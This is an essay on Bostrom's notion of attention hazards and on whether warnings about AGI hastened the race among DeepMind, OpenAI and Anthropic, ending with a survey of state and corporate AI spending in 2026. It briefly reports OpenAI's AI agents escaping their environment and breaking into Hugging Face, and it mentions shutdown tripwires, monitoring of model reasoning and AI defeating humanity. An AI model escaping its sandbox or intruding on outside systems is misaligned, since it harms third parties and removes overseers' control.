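# Whether attention hazards still matter now that AI is a top priority for states and firms

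## What is an attention hazard?

An attention hazard is the risk that people create when they draw attention to a dangerous possibility, even one that is already public. The term comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the harm that true information can do. Writers on biological security and artificial intelligence (AI) have used it since. In the early 2010s, some people who feared the arrival of very capable AI also feared that discussing it might persuade governments and companies to race to build it. Governments and companies now race openly, but whether the worry still matters depends on details of the concept that casual use tends to blur.

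### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom starts with the wider category of information hazards, which he defines as risks from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An earlier draft (Bostrom 2009) opens with nearly the same definition, so people already had the vocabulary when the worry about AI took shape. His examples range from blueprints for thermonuclear weapons to his own grandfather, who could never watch a match live without giving away the result to Bostrom's father, who planned to see the repeat. The paper catalogues these harms but does not estimate how common or serious they are.

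A hazard here means a risk of harm, whether or not harm follows. In an explainer on the concept, the research group Convergence Analysis gives the example of a paper on a technology that looks dangerous but turns out to be safe. Writing that paper could still pose an information hazard. When nobody can give a specific reason to expect harm, the group prefers the weaker phrase "potential information hazard". Otherwise, the label would apply to all of biology.

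Some information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, is dangerous because of its detail. Bostrom calls this a data hazard. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes one that scientists tried to contain. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, which existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database.

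With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to create a risk without such detail, and sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough. After Hiroshima, every government with competent physicists knew that a fission bomb would work and could have its own people work out the rest.

Bostrom defines an attention hazard as the "mere drawing of attention to some particularly potent or relevant ideas or data" when this increases risk, even though people already "know" the ideas or data. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) describes an everyday case in its discussion of the ethics of studying papers that scientists post to a public archive. Some of those submissions contain sensitive information. Pennekamp and colleagues analysed them but did not release their analysis code. Although the papers were already public, the code would have let anyone easily find the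 affected ones.

Whether something is an idea hazard or an attention hazard depends on what the listener could already have found out. News of the first atomic explosion was an idea hazard. A speech in 1950 urging a small state to think harder about the bomb would have been an attention hazard, because its ministers would already have read about the bomb in the newspapers. Not all writers make this distinction. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) has no separate category for ideas, and its example of an attention hazard is the idea that a fraudster can use voice cloning, the artificial imitation of a particular person's voice, for phishing. The distinction is useful because people can sometimes keep a new idea secret, but once it is published they can only avoid making it conspicuous.

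### How a warning narrows the search

Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, and that finding out which would best serve a given purpose is a vast task for an adversary. Defenders face the same task, and they employ experts, who compare the threats and announce which ones frighten them most. An adversary who listens learns the result without doing the work. If security experts talk constantly about viral attacks, they signal that viruses are a more promising weapon than conventional explosives or chemicals. So the better defenders are at finding their own worst weaknesses, the more their conclusions help the adversary.

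An invented example illustrates how strong the effect can be. Suppose one house in a street of a hundred has a back window that does not lock, and a burglar will try five houses before giving up. If he chooses at random, he has a one in twenty chance of finding the window. Then a worried neighbour puts up a notice saying that one of the ten houses at the north end has a faulty window. The burglar tries five of those ten, and his chance rises to one in two. A notice with the house number would have made him certain to find it, but even the vague one makes his chance ten times higher. He could have learned everything in the notice by walking round the back of the houses.

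For this reason Bostrom thinks it a mistake to treat an idea as harmless to discuss because it is already public. A person could find a public idea but may not have done so, and further discussion makes it more salient.

Attention also carries a judgement of value. Ovadya and Whittlestone imagine a scammer who has realised that voice cloning would be useful but must still convince a superior that it works well enough to justify the cost. An alarmed statement from an authority could settle that argument for him. (Clumsy attempts to hush a subject up can have the same effect, since an adversary may infer that the secret is worth having.)

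People who raise the alarm usually mean well, but even a careful design can draw attention to a danger. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a way to test AI systems on high-stakes subjects without publishing the sensitive details. The test questions stay readable, though, and a list of questions that experts consider dangerous gives readers a fair idea of where the danger lies. Hiding the questions too is possible but would make the procedure more complicated.

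Bostrom explains how attention hazards work but does not estimate how often they occur. Two possible historical examples are the biological weapons programmes of wartime Japan and al-Qaeda, which Lewis and colleagues describe as partly a response to concern their enemies had expressed. But the argument assumes that the search for harmful ideas is what holds an adversary back. A shorter search makes little difference if the adversary lacks money, skill or any wish to do harm.

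### When the added risk is real

A warning therefore adds danger only if four things are true of someone who hears it:

1. The actor had not noticed the possibility, or had not taken it seriously.
2. The actor would not soon have noticed it anyway.
3. The actor can act on it.
4. The actor wants to do harm with it, or will pursue it carelessly enough to cause harm.

All four conditions have to hold for the same actor. A great power can build almost anything but has probably noticed the idea already, while a lone fanatic may not have noticed it but could not build it anyway. It is easy to overstate the danger by combining the great power's capacity with the fanatic's ignorance, even though no actor has both.

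Much of this reasoning comes from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), who asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They observe that an attacker may get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it independently, learning it from other attackers, or reading another paper on the same subject. The publication's counterfactual effect is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. That effect is close to zero for an actor who has reached saturation, meaning it is already so interested that more publicity hardly changes what it does.

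Shevlane and Dafoe do not want researchers to take comfort from the likelihood that someone else will publish, because if everyone reasons that way, everyone publishes. They want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right for choosing a norm, but a prediction of what one more article will do should still take the other articles into account.

Capacity depends on the idea as much as on the actor. Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state could make a nuclear weapon, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The method required no special resources, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility for publishing it.

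Shevlane and Dafoe use "Goldilocks zone" for the actors who are capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not capable enough to discover it. When only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the zone includes even strong groups, who gain from reading about it. It includes weak groups when almost anyone can use the result, as with ready-made code for breaking into computers. Lewis and colleagues add that defenders can share easily discovered information widely if the likely wrongdoers are few and sophisticated, because those wrongdoers probably have it already. If the wrongdoers are many and unsophisticated, publicising even an easy discovery is risky, since plenty of them would never have made it.

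Carelessness belongs in the list because harm does not require malice. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the Morris worm, which a graduate student released over computer networks without meaning harm and which proved far more virulent than he expected. Some current definitions would exclude such cases. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), which the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) produced for organisations that fund research, limits information hazards to cases with a high risk that malicious actors will exploit the information. That definition suits a funder worried about germ weapons, but it fits AI badly because people who feared an AI race mostly feared hurried developers, few of whom would have meant any harm.

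Some institutions are making such questions part of their formal procedures. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for a centre at RAND, a US policy research institute. The head of each project has to state whether the work is likely to discover an unknown type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or amplify an existing hazard. The last of these is very nearly Bostrom's attention hazard. If the answer is yes or maybe, the project head also has to state who could exploit the information and how severe the harm would be.

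### What the attention falls on

"Drawing attention to AI" can mean several things, each with a different potential audience. Shevlane and Dafoe caution against judging AI as a single technology, since a lie detector, a robot soldier and a program that passes for a human on a dating app may carry quite different risks. For attention hazards, it helps to ask how broad a subject the audience has to notice, from AI as a whole to a single application.

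At the largest scale, people draw attention to AI as a field. They argue that it will decide wars or make fortunes, and their listeners may conclude that they should build it. They often focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) finds definitions ranging from AI that handles economically relevant thinking to a new, superintelligent form of life. Because the term is so loose, a listener can become convinced that AGI is very valuable without learning anything about how to build it. The listeners who matter are therefore those with the money to find out, namely governments, investors and the leading developers (the few firms that train the most capable AI models). The worry of the early 2010s was about this kind of attention.

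People can also draw attention to a research method, such as a better way of training models. Researchers publish far more methods than anyone can try, so when a respected laboratory praises one, it shortens the search for everyone else. Using the method takes technical staff, though how many depends on what the laboratory has released. Shevlane and Dafoe think the scientific insight in a publication most helps strong groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. The code is more useful to weaker groups, and the trained model to those who cannot afford to train their own.

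Publicity can also draw attention to a specific harmful capability that AI makes possible. Ovadya and Whittlestone use voice cloning as an example. For it to lead to harm, someone with bad intentions has to learn about it, believe it will help, get it working, and find it worth continuing. Publicity mainly affects awareness. Groups that already doctor voice recordings for political ends are likely to notice cloning without it. Others may not, and once they do, the remaining steps can be easy. A cloned voice can be added to an existing phone scam, for example, particularly where callers can fake the number they ring from, as they easily could in the United States when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote.

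The actors who matter most for such capabilities are the lower-tier ones: criminals, terrorist groups, small states and individuals who lack the money or staff to follow AI research closely. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against forgetting them. Publication can inform these actors, many of whom have far less talent and computing power, even if it reveals nothing new to the most capable wrongdoers, such as states that run disinformation campaigns and may employ their own researchers. A government also needs to discover the importance of AI only once, whereas harmful uses keep multiplying, and each new one starts out obscure.

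The disputed claim is that the fear of drawing attention to AGI made sense in the early 2010s, when few people with power or money took the idea seriously, but makes none now, because the states and firms able to build AGI are already trying to. One objection is that a fraudster or a terrorist group may know that AI is important and still have missed the one capability that would serve their purpose, so a warning about it could do real damage. The other objection favors speaking openly, and applies to the early 2010s as much as to the present. Silence has its own risks, because the people who could prevent a harm also need to hear about it, so a warning may be worth giving even when it creates a genuine attention hazard.

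## Was it reasonable in the early 2010s to worry about drawing attention to AGI?

In the early 2010s, a public warning about AGI would often have been the first time a minister or investor heard of it. Several people who heard such warnings went on to found companies that now lead the field. It is harder to tell how much the warnings influenced them, and whether others would have founded similar companies a few years later anyway.

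### Who took AGI seriously

On Halloween 2009 the researcher Shane Legg gave a talk on machine superintelligence to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009) reported two days later, in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, that the talk ended with a slide headed "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario". The following year Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London company that openly aimed to build AGI.

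Hardly anyone else had that aim. One exception was the Singularity Institute, a California non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its leading thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, believed that a superintelligent machine would be catastrophic unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute hoped to build a safe one itself with a small team. It had little money, and even its first grant from the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in 2016, was only $500,000. Mainstream AI researchers mostly avoided the subject. As late as 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

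Some people who worried about AI in the early 2010s complained that the risk got too little attention. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, told a physics conference in Copenhagen in August 2011 that he wished more people would think about the risk of dealing with a vastly more intelligent species. According to *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post by an audience member, Tallinn had no doubt that people would create such an AI in the near future. At around the same time, Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of academic AI, said in an interview that blogs on the subject mostly reached people who were already convinced, and asked how anyone could get through to viewers of Fox News.

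Tallinn had also tried to persuade Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn asked for research on devices such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it strayed from expected behaviour. Karnofsky thought this was like trying to design Facebook before people were using the internet. Tallinn agreed that it was early, but he put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared his state of mind to that of someone with a terminal disease.

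Others were already worried about AI races. Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, argued that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, so states might pursue even very dangerous research to get ahead. He used the nuclear arms race as his model, but thought a small difference in AI research progress could produce a far larger military gap.

Tallinn's wish conflicts with Shulman's fear. A government that has never considered AGI will not race to build it, but warning it of the danger means explaining that AGI would be extraordinarily powerful, which is also the reason to want it first. In 2011, a defence ministry or a billionaire met most of the conditions under which a warning does harm. They had not taken the idea seriously, they could pay for an attempt, and competition might make them careless. It was much less clear whether they would soon have noticed AGI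 anyway. Karnofsky's comparison with Facebook suggests how remote AGI looked, even to someone willing to spend an afternoon discussing it.

### How a warning becomes a race

Karnofsky later came round to Tallinn's view and directed large sums towards work on AI risk. He also came to believe that warnings could backfire, and gives a simplified story of how this happens in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023).

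Suppose you want a friend to care about AI risk. You have to convince them that AI could become enormously powerful within our lifetimes and that building it hastily could be dangerous. The second point won't matter to someone who doubts the first, so you start with AI's power. Unfortunately, that point is also much easier to understand. Your friend takes it in, misses the danger, and tries to make sure that people or countries they like build powerful AI first.

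Karnofsky calls the friend's outlook the competition frame, in which what matters is whether the right or the wrong people reach AGI first. In the caution frame, a furious race could leave everybody worse off, because AI systems might form dangerous goals of their own and defeat humanity, or because people might rush to lock in their own values. The two frames often lead people to want opposite things. Someone focused on competition may push for more investment in a favoured country or company, while someone focused on caution would rather discourage investment in AI and have laboratories think hard before they publish a result or scale it up. Karnofsky sees merit in both frames but expects people to overrate competition by default.

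He is wary of vague alarm as well as enthusiasm, because "dangerous" tends to suggest "powerful and important". He would rather people spread the message that an AI might turn on the humans who built it, since that gives listeners a reason not to want to be the first to build one. In his own series of essays on AI, he raised the danger of AI with the wrong goals before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive. He accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them out, because he thought hosts who came to him would treat the subject more carefully.

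A warning can start a race even if most people who hear it respond well. Suppose it reaches a hundred very rich people, and ninety-nine either ignore it or conclude that everyone should slow down, while the last founds a laboratory. The audience is now more careful on average, but the field has gained a well-funded competitor that the other ninety-nine cannot easily remove.

Karnofsky writes that he has seen something like his story happen in several significant cases, but he declines to name them, so readers can't check this. The friend in the story races because the argument about danger never sank in. The story leaves out people who understood that argument and raced because of it, and they turned out to matter a great deal. They reasoned that if AGI is dangerous and somebody will build it regardless, it should be somebody careful. Karnofsky does count such people under the competition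 frame, giving the example of speeding up laboratories whose leaders seem likely to make wise decisions. But his main remedy, explaining the danger in more detail, would not have stopped them and might have made them keener to race.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The founders of DeepMind were already interested in AGI and needed money. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to the investor Peter Thiel at an event that Thiel hosted with the Singularity Institute. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book on DeepMind that draws on an interview with Thiel, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot. Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years, and Yudkowsky had never recommended a company to him before. Thiel's fund invested, although his partner Luke Nosek did more to push the deal through. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for about $400 million and agreed to set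 up an AI ethics board as a condition of the sale.

This was a private introduction that could have worked just as well if the general public had never heard of AGI, so we can learn little from it about the danger of newspaper articles. But it suggests that a small circle of people who met to discuss superintelligence could steer money towards it, even when some of them feared the result.

Publicity played a clearer part in the founding of OpenAI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. Elon Musk recommended it to his followers that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A few months later he emailed Musk that almost certainly no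 one could stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

That email became public through the lawsuit between the two men, and it is about as direct as evidence of this kind gets. Altman accepts that AI is dangerous, assumes that nobody can stop it, and proposes to join in. He also mentions Google, which by then owned DeepMind, so an investment that Yudkowsky had helped to arrange in 2010 had contributed to the rival that Altman wanted to beat in 2015.

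OpenAI launched that December with pledges of $1 billion and a promise of openness. People worried about AI risk objected at once, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who questioned whether anyone should make the technology open. Hassabis raised Alexander's essay with Musk. In early 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, commented that it would make sense to become less open as AGI drew nearer. By 2017 Greg Brockman, another founder, was writing in his journal that they would soon look back on the days when the "enemy was just DM", meaning DeepMind. Within two years of the launch, some of OpenAI's leaders were describing their work in the language of the competition frame.

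Money from people worried about AI risk helped as well. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. The grant equaled 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged, but TechCrunch later reported that only about $133 million of the pledges had arrived, which would make Open Philanthropy's share more than a fifth. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

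On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote in a post, reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot, that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

The newsletter presents Altman's remark as a retort, made two months after a public exchange between him and Yudkowsky, and Altman had a motive to needle a critic who thought his company might end the world. Nobody could measure whether Yudkowsky did more than "anyone else", but Altman's specific claims are stronger. He was an outsider to DeepMind, but Mallaby's account supports what he said about it. He helped make the decision he described at OpenAI, though he also had good reason to share the responsibility for it.

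It also doesn't follow that safety remained the motive. In October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company release a small model that people could run on their own computers, before the rival firm Stability or someone else did. In the email, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced from the evidence in the lawsuit, he wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. A reader could take that as a way of limiting the spread of AI or of depriving competitors of funding, since the release would serve either aim.

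Anthropic came directly out of OpenAI. Amodei had been lead author on the influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and had run OpenAI's safety team before leading the effort to train GPT-3, a much larger language model than its predecessors. He and a group of colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company devoted to safe AI. It is hard to imagine that company existing without public concern about AGI. But by then its founders had experience building the world's largest models, and they might well have gone on building them somewhere else.

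### Did people worried about AI speed it up?

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, makes a broader accusation in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, did much of the work that advanced AI over the past decade, and that they presented this work as safety research at each of the three companies.

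His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained towards the kind they prefer. Christiano and others developed it as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, but it also made language models much more pleasant to use. Amodei argued for larger models partly because he wanted models good enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Some researchers joined WebGPT, another OpenAI project, which let a model look things up on the internet, because they thought it would make models more honest. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

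The same ideas then moved between companies. DeepMind's leaders had paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's early language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI. Irving could not openly describe his old employer's unreleased models, but he urged his new colleagues to step up their efforts, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on DeepMind's first large language model. Anthropic's first paper described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way of tackling alignment directly. Ngo found this absurd because the researchers were inventing the assistant in order to have something to align.

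Most of this concerns engineering rather than attention. Better training methods would have made models more useful even if nobody had publicised AGI. Irving's message to DeepMind is a much clearer example of drawing attention, since he told a capable organisation that it was overlooking something valuable. So is the 2020 paper on scaling laws from Amodei's team, which showed how predictably language models improve as they grow. Ngo credits it with alerting academic researchers to the plausibility of AGI. Publicity also had an indirect effect, because it drew talented people into work on AI risk and some of them then built the systems.

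Ngo complains that a group of people set out to advance safety ahead of capability, achieved something close to the opposite, and have not held one another to account. He does not claim to know whether faster AI has been bad for the world, which would require the sort of large-scale calculation he says he cannot do reliably. He prefers to ask people to choose as if they were choosing for many others too, much as Shevlane and Dafoe ask what norm a whole field should follow.

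Sam Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, replied that Ngo's argument depends on showing that alignment work made things worse overall. Marks agrees that in many cases it made AI more commercially valuable. But he points out that current systems mostly don't cause the havoc they could, and that they produce readable text that roughly narrates their reasoning, which lets people monitor them. Ngo answered that many things had gone better than he expected, but he attributed most of them to luck. Neither can show how the same models would have behaved if safety researchers had stayed out of the companies.

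Christiano has offered another defence. If researchers hold back while computers keep getting cheaper, unused computing power builds up, which people in the field call an overhang. When someone eventually uses it, AI improves dangerously suddenly. Starting earlier would bring powerful AI sooner but might leave more time to study it at each stage. Ngo thinks people used this argument to excuse speeding up whatever they were working on, always assuming that something else would still slow AI down. He recalls Altman arguing that faster progress would reduce the overhang. Ngo says he was then shocked to hear that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would increase it.

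Whether publicity brought the race forward is a separate question from whether an earlier race was worse. Someone could accept that Yudkowsky's publicity led to OpenAI and still hold that starting earlier and progressing more slowly was safer. Karnofsky makes a similar judgement. He thinks that if nobody had tried to raise awareness, there might be more time left but almost no one working on the risks, and he considers that worse on balance. He may be right, but he was hardly a neutral judge, because he had helped to fund OpenAI and had close ties to its staff.

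### Would the money have come anyway?

Investors had other reasons to fund AI. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the next best entry. Google bought the winning team's company within months, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory at the end of 2013. Both moves came before *Superintelligence* was published, and companies that wanted to sort photographs or sell advertising could already see the value of image recognition.

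Google researchers also invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021. Google was slow to offer LaMDA to the public, but the project shows that a large company could come close to a product like ChatGPT without a founder who feared extinction. ChatGPT's popularity after its release in November 2022 brought billions of dollars into the field. Its user numbers gave investors in 2023 a reason to invest even if they had never heard of AI risk.

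Most of the industry had paid little attention to AGI. A respondent to Ngo who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company advised researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of internal campaigning. Ngo remembers that even the two DeepMind teams that took AGI most seriously had trouble recruiting. If fear of AGI had so little influence inside a company whose founders had spoken about it for years, it cannot explain why thousands of engineers went to work on neural networks elsewhere.

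Companies could invest in neural networks without racing to build AGI. From 2012 they paid for systems that recognised speech, ranked search results or labelled images. Betting heavily on one very large general model was a different decision, and the people worried about AGI were unusually early to make it. Around 2018 Amodei was sharing a long document with his circle arguing that large amounts of computing power would be enough. When the safety researcher Jan Leike suggested in a 2019 talk at DeepMind that AGI might be about six years away, Ngo thinks almost nobody there agreed except Legg.

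The commercial explanation also overlaps with the one it is supposed to replace. ChatGPT's success would have attracted money whatever its makers believed, but OpenAI made it, and Altman says that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Separating the two explanations requires estimating when another company would have released something equally popular. Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers and Altman's talent for raising money, could have started the present race. Ngo, though also critical of the same people, thinks Hao overlooks how quickly computing was getting cheaper, which would eventually have brought large models within reach of other companies.

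One respondent to Ngo estimates that people worried about AI sped up its development by at most 24 to 48 months, arguing that the growth in computing power was already under way at unrelated organisations as early as 2012. He gives no calculation, so the estimate deserves little weight. If he is right, something like the ChatGPT of November 2022 would have appeared by November 2026 at the latest without their influence. Even this sceptical estimate allows for an effect of several years, which is a long time in a field that now changes by the month.

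The effect of a decade of books, talks and introductions on the AI industry is far harder to estimate than the effect of training ChatGPT on human feedback, and people who knew that work at first hand cannot settle even the narrower question. Christiano says that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. Ngo cites an earlier OpenAI study in which people preferred a model trained on human feedback to one more than a hundred times larger without it. A colleague objected that the smaller model had probably learned to please those particular judges, and Ngo conceded that this could bring the number "a long way down".

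Motives are no easier to establish. Ngo criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back the scaling laws paper. Readers then told him that OpenAI had delayed publication for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the criticism, though he suspected that this source was too charitable. Emails are better evidence because they date from the time of the decision, but people also write them to persuade. Altman's 2015 email to Musk reflects what he thought would appeal to Musk as well as what he believed.

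A few people did stay silent, and their cases test more directly whether silence helped. More than a year before it became common knowledge, someone who writes online as Janus noticed that language models reason better when they write out their steps. According to Ngo, she avoided publicising this for fear of speeding AI up. Another researcher urged EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, to keep quiet about the same technique. He now doubts that this made a difference and is not sure he would do it again. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back to avoid accelerating the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT within months. By 2022, a group that held back a development could delay it only until another group reached it.

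Restraint did little in 2022, but it could have done more in 2010. When Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, few investors would have listened to a company that promised AGI, and rivals were not lining up to pitch the same idea. A single introduction or persuasive book could plausibly have decided whether a project existed. The 2012 results, and each success after them, made it more likely that investors would fund the field without prompting, but somebody considering a public warning in 2011 could not have known how soon that would happen. The worry was reasonable given what people knew then, and what happened with OpenAI shows that it was at least partly correct. Its weakest point was the assumption that the danger came from people who would miss the warning about safety, since some of the most consequential listeners took it seriously.

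## How much attention do states and firms already pay to AGI?

By late 2026, firms and investors clearly spend heavily on advanced AI, and governments clearly treat AI as a priority. There is less evidence that governments want or fear AGI in particular, and some of what people cite is about AI in general. A defence minister can believe that AI will decide whose drones win the next war without ever having considered AI that could do most human jobs. People who call the worry about attention hazards outdated usually say that everyone who matters has noticed AI by now, which could mean any of these three things.

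### What the money is buying

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build much of the computing capacity that AI runs on. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that together they spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, up from the little over $640 billion they forecast in January. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times what it plans to invest this year. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that one of the remaining limits on the AI race is whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of spending over the next five years.

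Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the quarter, about $27.6 billion went outside its cloud division. But AI is the main reason for the increase, and it is straining the companies' budgets. Over the past twelve months the four companies had $62 billion of cash left after investment, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in.

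Investors are paying close attention, but mostly to revenue, which they can trade on without an opinion about AGI. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, describes how Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value at the end of October. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its total revenue and profit fell short of forecasts. Microsoft's shares rose that week after its cloud business grew by 48%.

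Fitzgerald also records how often superintelligence comes up in the companies' quarterly reports, and found no mentions for Amazon or Google. Amazon's management described a cloud business with a trillion dollars of annual revenue as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. Executives may well think about superintelligence without mentioning it to analysts. Google owns DeepMind, and Meta put the word "Superintelligence" in the name of its AI division in 2025. Still, Amazon and Google can evidently spend these sums without promising their shareholders superintelligence.

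The leading developers talk about AGI openly. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also spoke of AGI's arrival around that time.

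The people running these companies already know that AGI is possible and that it might go wrong, so news coverage would not alert them to either. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI paused parts of its development work in response. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

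Much of the money behind AI companies comes from people who have never thought about AGI. A pension fund that buys Microsoft shares because the cloud business is growing also helps to pay for the data centres that OpenAI uses. Investors as a group may therefore already be paying as much attention to AI as they can, while many of them could still be persuaded either way about AGI.

### AI as a government priority

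The Biden and Trump administrations have both treated AI as a matter of national rivalry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account in which private conversations with President Biden's senior staff always came back to China and the fear of losing to it on AI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop US states from passing laws that conflicted with a national strategy of "global AI dominance".

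Treating AI as a priority has mostly meant trying to win the competition over it. Ferguson describes the lack of federal regulation as a conscious choice, and notes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of only $10 million, less than a leading laboratory may pay one senior researcher. State legislators have been more active, introducing around 370 AI-related measures in 2026 by June, almost a third of them in chambers that Republicans control.

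On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than three weeks later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name is weak evidence that the White House had begun to take superintelligence seriously, because Trump had already been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

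The membership is more informative. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, and the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Presidents don't usually give that much senior time to something they consider minor. Trump wrote that the force would keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans. He could want both and still think that talk of extinction is a hoax. The change is good evidence that he is paying more attention to AI, but weak evidence that he has changed his mind about the danger.

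Other governments have also funded, tested or regulated AI. Britain set up the first state institute for testing advanced models in 2023. The European Union has a comprehensive AI law and in 2025 announced a plan to raise €200 billion of investment. Ferguson doubts that the EU's rules will have much effect, because its only notable AI company is France's Mistral. Saudi Arabia founded a state-owned AI company, Humain, in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a giant data-centre campus for American firms. In China, the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for the industry, and the authorities told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States.

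A government could do all of these things without believing that AGI is near. If it expected AI to resemble electricity or the internet, it would still want the factories, the tax revenue and the military uses, and it would worry about depending on foreign suppliers.

### Do governments mean AGI?

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the clearest call in Washington for a state AGI project. In 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. But the commission can only advise Congress. A year after its report, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with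 AI.

Senior officials sometimes come close to the same view without using the term. In September 2026 Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". He was talking about AI, but he probably had in mind something far more important than a better search engine.

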